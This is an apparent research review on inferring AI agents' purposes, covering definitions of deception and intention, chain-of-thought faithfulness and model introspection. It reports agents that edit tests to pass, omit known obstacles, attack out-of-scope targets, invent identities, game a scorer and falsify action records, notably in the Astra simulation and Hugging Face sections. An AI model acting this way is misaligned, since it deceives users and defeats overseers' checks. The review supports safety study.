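An agent that has acquired the wrong purpose may find that misleading people helps it. Kenton and colleagues adapt their definition of deception from Searcy and Nowicki's work on animal signals. Spelled out, it has three conditions:

1. The person registers something, Y, from the agent. Y may be the absence of a signal. In the running example, Y is the message "I fixed the bug".
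2. The person responds in a way that (a) benefits the agent and (b) is appropriate if Y means X. Here X is that the program now works. The user approves the work, which would be sensible if it did, and the approval counts towards the agent's reward.
3. X is not true. The program is still faulty.

Searcy and Nowicki leave silence out of their definition of deception because the animals they discuss are often rivals, who owe each other no information. Kenton and colleagues include it because people expect an AI system to cooperate with them. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that these later models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Such an omission would meet Kenton and colleagues' definition if it led the user to accept work they would otherwise have questioned, and if the agent benefited.

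Manipulation doesn't require a falsehood. Under the definition in Kenton and colleagues, an agent's communication is manipulative if:

1. The person registers something from the agent.
2. The person responds in a way that (a) benefits the agent and (b) results from at least one of three causes:
   - the message bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
   - the person adopted a faulty mental state, which can be an emotion or a desire as well as a belief;
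   - the person is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost if they don't do what it says.

An agent that threatens to stop work if the user insists on inspecting the tests would meet the last condition even if everything it said were true. Kenton and colleagues also mention flattery, guilt and playing on someone's fears. They admit that the definition covers some harmless entertainment and graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, but they would rather know about such cases than miss them.

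Neither definition mentions intent, so researchers can apply both to systems that may not have intentions. The benefit condition partly replaces intent by separating deception from error. Errors have so many causes, including chance, that developers may never eliminate them all. But developers decide what to reward in training, so they can try to ensure that systems don't benefit from falsehoods.

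This definition of deception also has drawbacks. An agent meets all three conditions if it sincerely but wrongly concludes that the expected results were out of date, tells the user so and wins approval. A developer may accept counting this as deception, since rewarding such mistakes will produce more of them, but the definition is less helpful to a user who wants to know whether the agent was trying to help. It also excludes a deliberate lie that the user ignores, because it requires the user to respond.

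Benefit is also harder to determine after training, when the agent may receive no reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead infer the agent's objective from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations and measure benefit against that. But then they have to work out the agent's purpose before they can say whether it is deceiving anyone, which is much of the difficulty that leaving out intent was meant to avoid.

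### AISI's simulations of agents exceeding their scope

After several cases in which models attacked real open-source projects, AISI built a simulation to see whether Astra would do something similar. According to OpenAI, the simulation gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise that covered only certain systems. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models wrote the responses to everything Astra did, so it couldn't reach any real system. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity.

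AISI was looking for one violation, a supply chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive the simulated developers. This fits Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception, except that the developers were language models too.

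AISI then changed the wording of the task. OpenAI reports that Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the stated scope didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the wording more explicitly ruled out internet access. The 29.2% is a separate measurement, so it can't be the baseline for this comparison.

Astra had usually noticed that the exercise had a limited scope. In a subset of runs that AISI had picked as more likely to produce violations, its reasoning considered the scope every time, but it still often attacked targets outside it. It tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time. The only replies were automatic messages telling it to use its best judgement, and 27% of the time it went ahead anyway, in some cases after its reasoning had identified the messages as automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire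 attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra justified its actions as not dangerous or not forbidden.

The main weakness of the test is that Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognized the simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. However, OpenAI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

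OpenAI evidently doesn't consider the problem solved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company later held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

### Unclear instructions or disregard of them

A thirtyfold drop after a change of wording is strong evidence that the unclear instruction mattered. If Astra ignored limits in general, stating the limit more clearly should have made little difference.

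Astra may still have had a fairly good idea of what the testers wanted, and treated it as binding only once they had written it down. Someone who can't tell whether an action is allowed, and asks, will normally wait for an answer. Astra went ahead on a reply it knew was automatic, which looks more like using the doubt as permission. This interpretation fits OpenAI's description of its models' behaviour in coding work. Such behaviour is a failure of intent alignment, even though clearer wording largely prevents it. The reasoning text can't settle the matter, since "this is not forbidden" could be an honest reading or an excuse.

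The two remaining violations are harder to blame on the wording, though a misreading or a belief that nothing was real could still explain them. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 0.05% and 1.4%. AISI's cheating study is better evidence that models sometimes disregard limits, because its tasks had clear rules that explicitly prohibited some of what the models did.

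In another comparison, OpenAI tested each model on simulated office work with and without a written policy on when to get the user's approval. The policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and its overall rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's overall rate fell only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%. Clear instructions seem to help most where a model has been filling gaps badly, but they don't prevent every failure.

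It would therefore help if the user in the running example wrote "change only the program, not the tests", which would probably stop the agent from editing the tests. An agent that wanted a working program would obey this instruction, but so might one that wanted only to pass the tests and had learned to respect explicit rules. The user would have a safer agent for this task but still wouldn't know what it was trying to achieve.

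## Working out an agent's purpose from what it does

Checking an agent's stated reasons requires establishing its purpose in another way. One method is to change what the agent stands to gain from its behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Having a reason and acting on it

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that someone may have a good reason to do something, and do it, but for a different reason (quoted in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a University of Notre Dame page on his paper). He was arguing against the view that explaining an action only means justifying it by citing beliefs and attitudes that make it reasonable. He held that those beliefs and attitudes must also cause the action.

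Suppose a coding agent has good evidence that the expected results in a test file are out of date, but it changes them because that is the quickest way to make the tests pass. It would have done so whatever the evidence showed. The explanation "they were out of date" is true and justifies the edit, but it isn't why the agent made it.

In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru says that most philosophers since Davidson have agreed that reasons cause actions. Capraru agrees, but thinks Davidson's argument for this view fails because opponents such as Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have answered it. Capraru's own argument is that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be an enormous coincidence if their reasons didn't help cause their actions. The causal view is also convenient for researchers studying an AI system, because they can test for a cause by changing it.

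### A definition of intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in a way that leads to such a test. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In their first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He knew the car would be destroyed but didn't intend it, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

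The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to find beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. It intends each of these steps because it could skip the step if the same result were guaranteed anyway.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he didn't intend this death.

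The full definition is longer partly because an agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but she wouldn't give for only one of these. Ward and colleagues therefore let the guarantee cover a set of outcomes together, but require that no smaller set be enough. This requirement excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives but doesn't care about.

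The other complication is chance. A spy sends signals to lure submarines into minefields, but sometimes a signal doesn't arrive and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it picks the minefield, the spy gets the desired result without having intentionally caused it. The definition therefore applies to particular "settings", or ways the random factors might turn out, and includes only those in which the guarantee is needed.

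### The definition as a causal diagram

Ward and colleagues make this precise with a structural causal influence model, a diagram with three kinds of variable: chance events, the agent's decision, and utility, which measures how good the result is for the agent. Arrows show what affects what. A function computes each variable except the decision from the variables pointing to it and some random input. A policy is a rule for choosing the decision from what the agent can observe.

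Write π for the policy the agent follows and π′ for an alternative it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes a set of outcomes *Y* in a set of settings *W* if:

*E*(*U* under π) ≤ *E*(*U* under π′, with *Y* fixed in *W*)

Here *E*(*U*) is the agent's expected total utility, and "fixed" means the outcomes take the values they would have had under π. No smaller *Y* or *W* may satisfy the inequality.

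One of their examples is an algorithm that recommends videos. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive. The algorithm gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Showing addictive content always gets 1, while always showing comedy gets 0.5 on average, because users who prefer drama don't watch. If those users were guaranteed to watch, comedy would also get 1, so the algorithm that shows addictive content intentionally causes them to watch. A comparison with always showing drama gives the same result for users who prefer comedy.

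Now suppose that some users fall asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. The algorithm benefits, but it did not intend for them to fall asleep, because none of its choices could have changed whether they did. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision actually causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

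The arrows alone can be enough to rule out an intention, because an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. In Bob's case, an arrow runs from the fire to Alice's car, but none runs from the car to anything Bob cares about, so he cannot have intended the effect on the car. A complete path shows only that an intention is possible. Whether the agent has it also depends on the functions and probabilities.

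### Testing for intention through behaviour

This definition requires knowledge of the agent's beliefs and utility, which are hard to examine in a real AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version that doesn't require the observer to know the agent's goals. The observer fixes an outcome at the value the agent's policy would have produced and checks whether the agent now follows a different policy. If it does, and fixing only part of the outcome would not have changed its policy, the agent behaviourally intended that outcome.

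They prove that the two definitions agree under two conditions:

1. The agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises its expected utility however the observer changes the environment.
2. It chooses its policy over the alternative only when the policy earns strictly more.

The proof starts from the fact that fixing an outcome at the value π produces doesn't change how much π earns. If π still earned strictly more than the alternative, an optimal agent would keep it, so a switch shows that the alternative has become at least as good, as the original definition requires. Conversely, if fixing the outcome makes the alternative better than π, an optimal agent switches. If it makes the two equally good, an optimal agent could follow either, and the second condition ensures that it switches.

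A language agent probably meets neither condition exactly. The test will miss an intention if the agent carries on out of habit when it has nothing left to gain. The test may also wrongly indicate an intention if the agent misunderstands the changed situation and changes its behaviour for an unrelated reason.

### CoinRun and GPT-4

The CoinRun agents, which learned to run to the end of a video game level instead of collecting the coin, are a fairly clear example. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of such an agent, guaranteeing it the coin, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained on levels with coins in many different places stopped travelling to the end when a coin was placed directly in front of them, so Ward and colleagues conclude that these agents intended to get it. A complete test would also have to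 check combinations of outcomes, which they say is infeasible in practice.

They then tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time. They told it that its goal was to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit and invited the user to guess. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 just agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the question mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 went on hinting at bananas. It therefore intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple". In another version, they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first, and towards "banana" after the user had said "monkey".

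GPT-4 also showed an intention that the prompt had not given it. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

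The test gave a doubtful result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Under the test, this implied that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives, because it refused once the user already had that knowledge.

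Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, just as Louis didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle. In that case it never intended to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have understood the text from the start, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. They think the original intention might then have been real. In both explanations, besides fixing the outcome, the sentence changed what GPT-4 believed or how it weighed its goals.

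This is a serious difficulty for language models, since any words an experimenter adds to a prompt may have side effects. It is also hard to define a change of policy when small changes of wording can change a system's answers. Ward and colleagues counted any change in the answer's meaning as a change of policy. They present the GPT-4 cases as demonstrations, with one response for each prompt, so these cases don't show how consistently the model behaves.

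### Applying the test to the coding agent

The simplest way to check the purpose of the agent in the running example is to tell it that the tests already pass but the bug remains. It should carry on if it wanted a working program, but has nothing left to do if it wanted the tests to pass. Other changes would help to separate these purposes from a third possibility, that the agent wants the user's approval.

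| What the agent learns | Wants a working program | Wants the tests to pass | Wants the user's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests pass, but the bug remains. | Keeps repairing the program. | Stops. | Depends on whether it expects the user to notice the bug. |
| The program works, but the tests fail because the expected results are wrong. | Has nothing left to repair. | Keeps trying to get a pass. | Depends on what it expects the user to check. |
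| The user has accepted the work and won't look at it again, but the bug remains and the tests fail. | Keeps repairing the program. | Keeps trying to get a pass. | Stops. |

The third row matters because this test of purpose detects means as well as ends. An agent that stops when the tests pass may have wanted them to pass only because it expected that to win approval.

The translation case shows what could go wrong here. An agent with no interest in a working program might take "the bug remains" as a request to fix it, and carry on for that reason. It would be better for the experimenter to supply tests that pass from the start and a program that visibly gives wrong answers, then let the agent discover both. The agent might also not believe what it is told, and an outcome is guaranteed, as far as the agent's intentions are concerned, only if the agent believes it is. With this setup, a coding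 agent can run the tests to check.

The experimenter would also need to run each version many times and compare how often the agent carries on. Adding a version with an equally prominent but irrelevant change would show how much of the difference comes from changing the task at all. Even then, an agent that recognised the experiment might behave as it thought the experimenter wanted.

### Whether language models have purposes at all

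Some researchers doubt that a language model has any purpose to find. Ward and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Murray Shanahan warns against applying words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" to AI systems. Shanahan has also suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, the model writes what a certain kind of character would write, and the character's goals need not be the model's own. The banana experiment fits this description, since GPT-4 pursued its goal only because the prompt told it to.

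Taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance" means treating something as an agent with beliefs and goals because this is a good way to predict its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues note that researchers take this stance when they draw a causal diagram of an AI system. The system's objective doesn't have to correspond to anything obvious in the machine, as long as treating it as if it pursued that objective gives good predictions.

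Ward and colleagues make a similar reply to Shanahan. Their behavioural definition requires only that a system adapts to changes in its situation in a stable way, which an observer can check. If a model reliably plays a character that edits tests to get a pass, its user has the same problem whether the goal belongs to the character or the model. But if the role-play view is right, a purpose that shows up under one prompt may disappear under another, so researchers would have to repeat the test on the kinds of prompt the agent will receive.

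The behavioural definition may also cover too much. A thermostat turns the heating off if sunshine warms the room, so by this definition it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition may attribute intent to a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that are better modelled as maximising utility. They argue that GPT-4 is close enough to such a system because it adapts fairly well across many tasks, but conclude that it is unclear how far their assumptions hold for language models. The test therefore supports a narrow claim, such as that an agent edited a particular file to get a pass, better than it supports a claim about a model's general goals.

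The argument resurfaced in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* (2026) criticises news coverage for exaggerating the models' agency and playing down or hiding the people who trained and tested them. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defended attributing motives to the agents in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. She agreed that their drives are in many ways alien, but thought it would be silly not to describe them as having goals, because models learn human concepts from human text and reinforcement learning then trains them to pursue goals creatively.

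Patel distinguished a trained inclination, like a smoker's craving, from a plan based on a detailed picture of how a grader works. Cotra saw both in the attack. She said OpenAI's report indicated that training had reinforced some of the individual behaviours. Training could not have reinforced the whole plan, she argued, because the agents never attacked Hugging Face in training. An agent can have a purpose in this sense and its developers can still be responsible for it, so none of this conflicts with the complaint about news coverage.

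### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each had to retrieve a hidden flag by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. This was impossible for many of them. An early account, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, described their motive as finding the answer key. The following month, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The newsletter Platformer then acknowledged that this investigation had corrected the motive Platformer had reported.

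The investigators worked out the agents' purposes largely from their chains of thought. They had AI agents label the reasons given by each of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for joining, and an agent could have several labels. The labels included an interest in the scorer for 97 agents, finding a solution or records of earlier attempts for 89, obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials for 66, and helping other agents for only 21. When the labelling agents had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding or getting access to the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

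These figures don't rule out the original explanation, since most agents showed some interest in solutions or records. The ranking is also uncertain. Wijk and colleagues say that the two main motives were often hard to separate, that they had no time to inspect the labels in detail, and that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

The agents' behaviour gives some independent support. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they took four hours to develop a universal way of cheating. They could then work out the flag for any task, yet they kept searching. This is close to Ward and colleagues' test, with the outcome fixed by accident. If the agents had wanted only the flag, they could have submitted it and stopped. They carried on because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version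 of the test included no such check, but the agents' intentions depended on what they believed.

Another, weaker piece of behavioural evidence comes from an agent that directed much of the cheating. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to attack, and it seemed to lose interest after the agents it sent to look found no connection. But the record of its activity ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

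The labels are also less reliable because GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned them, was the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The chains of thought are also stated reasons, so they can't independently confirm a motive. They are slightly stronger evidence because the agents discussed cheating openly in them and showed little interest in altering their reasoning, though they did try to falsify records of their actions.

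A deliberate experiment would give a firmer answer. Researchers could run the agents again, convince some of them that nobody would check how they had obtained the flag, and count how many still looked for information about the scorer. Cotra told Patel that her team could not even vary the type of impossible task to see what had driven the behaviour, because OpenAI had shut down the main model involved, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

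## How the text of an explanation is produced

Much of the evidence about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face came from their chains of thought. How much to trust that text depends on whether it helped cause the attack or merely accompanied it.

A language model writes every kind of explanation by reading the text so far and adding one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Explanations differ in how they are connected to the agent's behaviour. A stored plan or a chain of thought can influence the action that follows, though the model may not depend on it. A report or answer given after the action is reliable only if the model can still determine what caused the action.

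### Plans that the agent reads back

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think people can read a language agent's goals because its software uses the stored sentences as the beliefs and desires they appear to be. In Smallville, for example, the software uses an agent's stored goals and memories to plan each day, and the agent acts on the plan. The memories include general conclusions the language model has drawn, some about the agent's values. If someone replaced the agent Sam Moore's goal of winning the election with another, his next plan should change accordingly.

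They accept that the network that writes the plan is hard to interpret, but argue that a person's neurons are too, and we still explain what people do by their beliefs and desires. They also expect an agent's reasons to predict what it would do in other circumstances. For example, they argue that if GPT-4 were asked for the pros and cons of a plan, its answers would reliably match the changes it would make to the plan if the situation were different.

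In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that stored words need not mean what they appear to mean, since a programmer could write software that stores the opposite of each task and reverses it before the agent acts. The two philosophers replied that anyone who knew how the software worked could still translate the stored text. That is a fair reply about the software, which people wrote and can inspect, but it doesn't help with the language model, which interprets the stored sentences in ways nobody wrote down.

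Another reader worried that the model might act on more than the text contains, as in the paper's example of a model that plans a Valentine's Day party in a way that serves its hidden goals. The philosophers replied that a model answers huge numbers of unrelated prompts and keeps no memory of them, so it would struggle to recognise an agent's prompt or to store a scheme where people wouldn't find it. The reader answered that a prompt listing failed attempts at a task makes an agent easy to recognise, and that the model wouldn't need to store a scheme if it would arrive at the same one whenever it was given a similar prompt.

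The point about storage seems right, and it applies even if the model has no scheme. A model that prefers passing the tests quickly to fixing the program properly will have that preference in every session, and the plan file may not show it. The plan "find the cause, fix it, run the tests" suits both an agent whose goal is a working program and one whose goal is only to pass the tests.

A plan might also reflect something in the prompt that it never mentions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which a hint such as "I think the answer is (B)" changed a model's answer, but the model's reasoning didn't mention the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried, because they thought agents would not receive biased prompts and they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But agents now read web pages, files and their users' opinions, any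 of which could contain a hint. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, found that all eleven newer models they tested followed simple hints to some extent, often without mentioning them.

A stored plan is fairly good evidence of what the agent will try to do next, but weaker evidence of why the model chose those steps.

### Reasoning as working memory

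Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to contain useful information. One is that models need a chain of thought for hard tasks.

Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, for this token and the ones before it. A calculation in which every step needs the result of the previous one will therefore run out of layers if it has enough steps. To continue, the model has to write an intermediate result as text, which then passes through the stack from the first layer.

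Suppose a calculation needs 100 successive steps and a model with 42 layers can do at most one step per layer. The model would have to write down an intermediate result at least twice. Real calculations don't divide so neatly, but the number of layers still limits how many successive steps a model can do before it writes down a result.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough, and that people can understand this text by default. The second conclusion depends on models having learned to write from human text and tending to use words as people do, not on the design of the network. A model could in principle give the words a private meaning.

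Even a readable chain of thought may leave out the most important thing, the agent's aim. An agent carrying out a difficult break-in needs to keep track of the steps, so it could write out every one, but it may not need to restate what it hopes to gain. Some harmful actions also require so little reasoning that the agent may not write any down. To make a failing test pass, an agent only has to copy the program's wrong output into the line for the expected result. By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face probably could not have developed their universal way of cheating without writing something down.

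The other ground is that models tend to reason openly even when nothing in the network forces them to, which makes it less dependable. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear which of the two grounds explains the cases in which researchers have caught misbehaviour by reading the reasoning.

### Inserting errors into the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model depends on its reasoning text by putting a mistake in the text. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) began with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. Some changes were numerical, such as turning a 2 into a 7, and others were verbal, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer.

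The model might follow the mistake to a wrong answer, point out the mistake and correct it, or reach the right answer as if the mistake weren't there. If the model gives a wrong answer, it was probably relying on the text.

The experiment used three small models and tested them on school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and hard reasoning problems. The figures measure how often a model followed the mistake.

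| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Multiple choice | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Without interference, Gemma answered 86.5% of the school mathematics questions correctly, 74.8% of the multiple-choice questions and 57.9% of the hard reasoning questions. It therefore relied more on its text for the sets on which it was less accurate. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed more of the mistakes. DeepSeek's model, which was trained on the output of a reasoning model, followed far fewer, and the share it followed didn't rise steadily with difficulty.

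The comparison is flawed because only the school mathematics questions received numerical changes. Jia and Mu therefore tested Gemma with both numerical and verbal changes on easy and hard arithmetic. Numerical changes led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on the easy problems and 64.5% on the hard ones, while verbal changes did so 6.5% and 18.6% of the time. Difficulty made a large difference for both kinds of change, and also among the multiple-choice questions, which all have the same format. Gemma followed 7.5% of the mistakes in high-school psychology and 53.7% in a category called global facts.

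Some of these rates are probably too high. Two people checked a sample by hand and found that the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers to the hard reasoning questions as wrong. In the randomly chosen part of that sample, they put the rate for these questions at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic method. Their rates for the other two sets were 15% for multiple choice and zero for school mathematics, so the three sets stayed in the same order.

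The experiment tests whether the text affects the answer, not whether it correctly describes the calculation inside the network. A model that ignores an inserted mistake may have detected and corrected it internally, and its original reasoning may have accurately described a calculation it could do without writing. A model that follows the mistake may also have used information that isn't in the text. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) makes this point about such tests in general.

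Jia and Mu see a problem for anyone who monitors reasoning. On easy tasks the text may have little to do with the answer, and on hard tasks the model may act on a bad step before anyone can stop it. The risk on hard tasks matters less for working out an agent's purpose, which people can often do afterwards. Hard tasks are better for this, because the answer depends on at least some of the reasoning the reader can see.

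### When models need less writing

Difficulty depends on the model, so a task that one model must work through in writing may be easy for its successor. Dhoot and colleagues measured this by comparing each model's accuracy when it could reason in writing with its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. Most models needed to write to multiply large numbers. Writing improved GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed it and gained at most 12. Most models could solve logic puzzles without writing, but gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, could not.

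*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) argues that stronger models can often solve a problem internally and then write a plausible explanation. The evidence that faithfulness declines steadily as models become more capable is mixed. Šekrst cites work by Lanham and colleagues in which larger models' reasoning seemed less faithful, but also a study by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues in which a model's dependence on its written reasoning varied with the demands of the problem and the model's training rather than its size.

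If models need their written reasoning less, its value will depend more on their tendency to reason openly. Dhoot and colleagues tested this by hiding a hint, which was a wrong answer, in a puzzle next to each question. A model had to solve the puzzle to find the hint, and there were five types of puzzle, including multiplication and logic. On every type, each model used the hint without mentioning it at a rate of 30% or less, even for puzzles that it could have solved without writing.

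That is encouraging, but nobody had told the models to conceal anything, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that training against a monitor could remove the habit. The same models also disclosed less about some hints that they could read without working anything out. A model that writes out its steps on a puzzle may not report what influenced a decision that needed no such steps.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. This is compatible with the position of Korbak and colleagues, who want to use such reasoning alongside other safeguards and don't expect it to be complete. A developer who relies on it would still need to test each new model, because results from an older one may not apply.

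### Reports written after the act

If the user asks the coding agent why it changed the expected results, the model reads the transcript and writes an answer. This answer may be only a plausible explanation that anyone with the transcript could give.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers let a model's ordinary random sampling pick one of several options, added the result to the transcript and asked the model to explain the choice. The explanations fit whichever option had been picked. In a control, the researchers put a secret choice and a reason for it into the transcript beforehand, and the model gave that reason when asked. The model could therefore report a reason that was already in the transcript, but it also explained choices for which no reason had been recorded.

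When a model explains an earlier decision, it may be able to use its activations as well as the transcript. Activations are large sets of numbers that the network computes as it reads or writes each token, and it can use those from earlier tokens when it writes later ones. They may contain information about the decision that the model never put into words. The model loses access to them if the software has replaced the relevant part of the session with a summary, and a different model reading the transcript would never have had them.

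*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models use this source. Lindsey asked Claude models to say what word came to mind when they read a sentence, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test with the activation pattern for "bread" added to the models' activations at the earlier sentence, they often said they had meant it. Adding the pattern after the forced reply didn't have this effect, so the models seem to have used their earlier activations to judge whether they had meant to say the word.

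But the model also invented a reason why the word had come to mind. An answer to "why did you do that?" may therefore be partly based on a real trace of what happened and partly made up, with nothing in the wording to show which part is which.

### Human confabulation

People also give false explanations of their own choices without knowing it, which psychologists call confabulation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) summarises a paper by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which healthy people explained why they preferred one item to another. Their reasons were plausible but didn't match how they had decided.

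A more dramatic case involves patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. Šekrst describes experiments in which researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right half. The patient stood up and walked, then gave a fluent explanation for doing so, even though the left half, which controls speech, had never received the word.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people compared pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. The experimenters sometimes swapped the responses before asking for a justification. Some participants defended the response they had rejected. Others didn't report noticing the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had apparently kept some trace of that choice. Lindsey's models similarly gave answers that were partly based on a real trace and partly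 invented.

The comparison works better for reports written after the act than for a chain of thought, which becomes part of the input for whatever the model does next. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this with a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. On the hard arithmetic problems in Jia and Mu's experiment, changing a number in the chain of thought usually changed the answer, so Šekrst goes too far in claiming that a chain of thought was never really the model's own reasoning.

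"Confabulation" also suggests an innocent mistake. Confabulating patients believe what they say, but nobody has shown that a model's false reports are sincere in any similar sense. The model may give a false reason because such reasons earned approval in training, or because giving it helps the model achieve a goal.

Researchers can return a model, unlike a person, to the moment of a decision and change one thing, by rerunning it from the same transcript with a sentence removed or an activation altered. They can therefore often test directly how far the model's explanation depends on what led to the decision, which psychologists have to infer in people.

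### Whether models have privileged access to their own states

A model has privileged access to its own states if it can learn something about them that an outside observer with the same record of its behaviour could not. Binder and colleagues found early evidence of this when they trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and it did better than other models that had learned to predict its behaviour. Song and colleagues later tested models' judgements about their own knowledge of language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities for sentences no better than other models' judgements did, and describes the overall evidence as mixed.

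An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues deals more directly with reasons for acting. According to Lindsey, they trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices by applying randomly generated weights to features of the options. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Since the weights produced the decisions, the models were correctly describing their reasons, though in a setting much simpler than a coding session.

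Explanations of particular answers also seem to contain some self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a model's explanation of one answer to predict its other behaviour, then replaced the explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better, even when the other model was stronger. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' general descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well. So a model may be better at explaining a particular answer than at describing its own character, which is a reason to ask a coding agent about a specific edit rather than about its goals in general.

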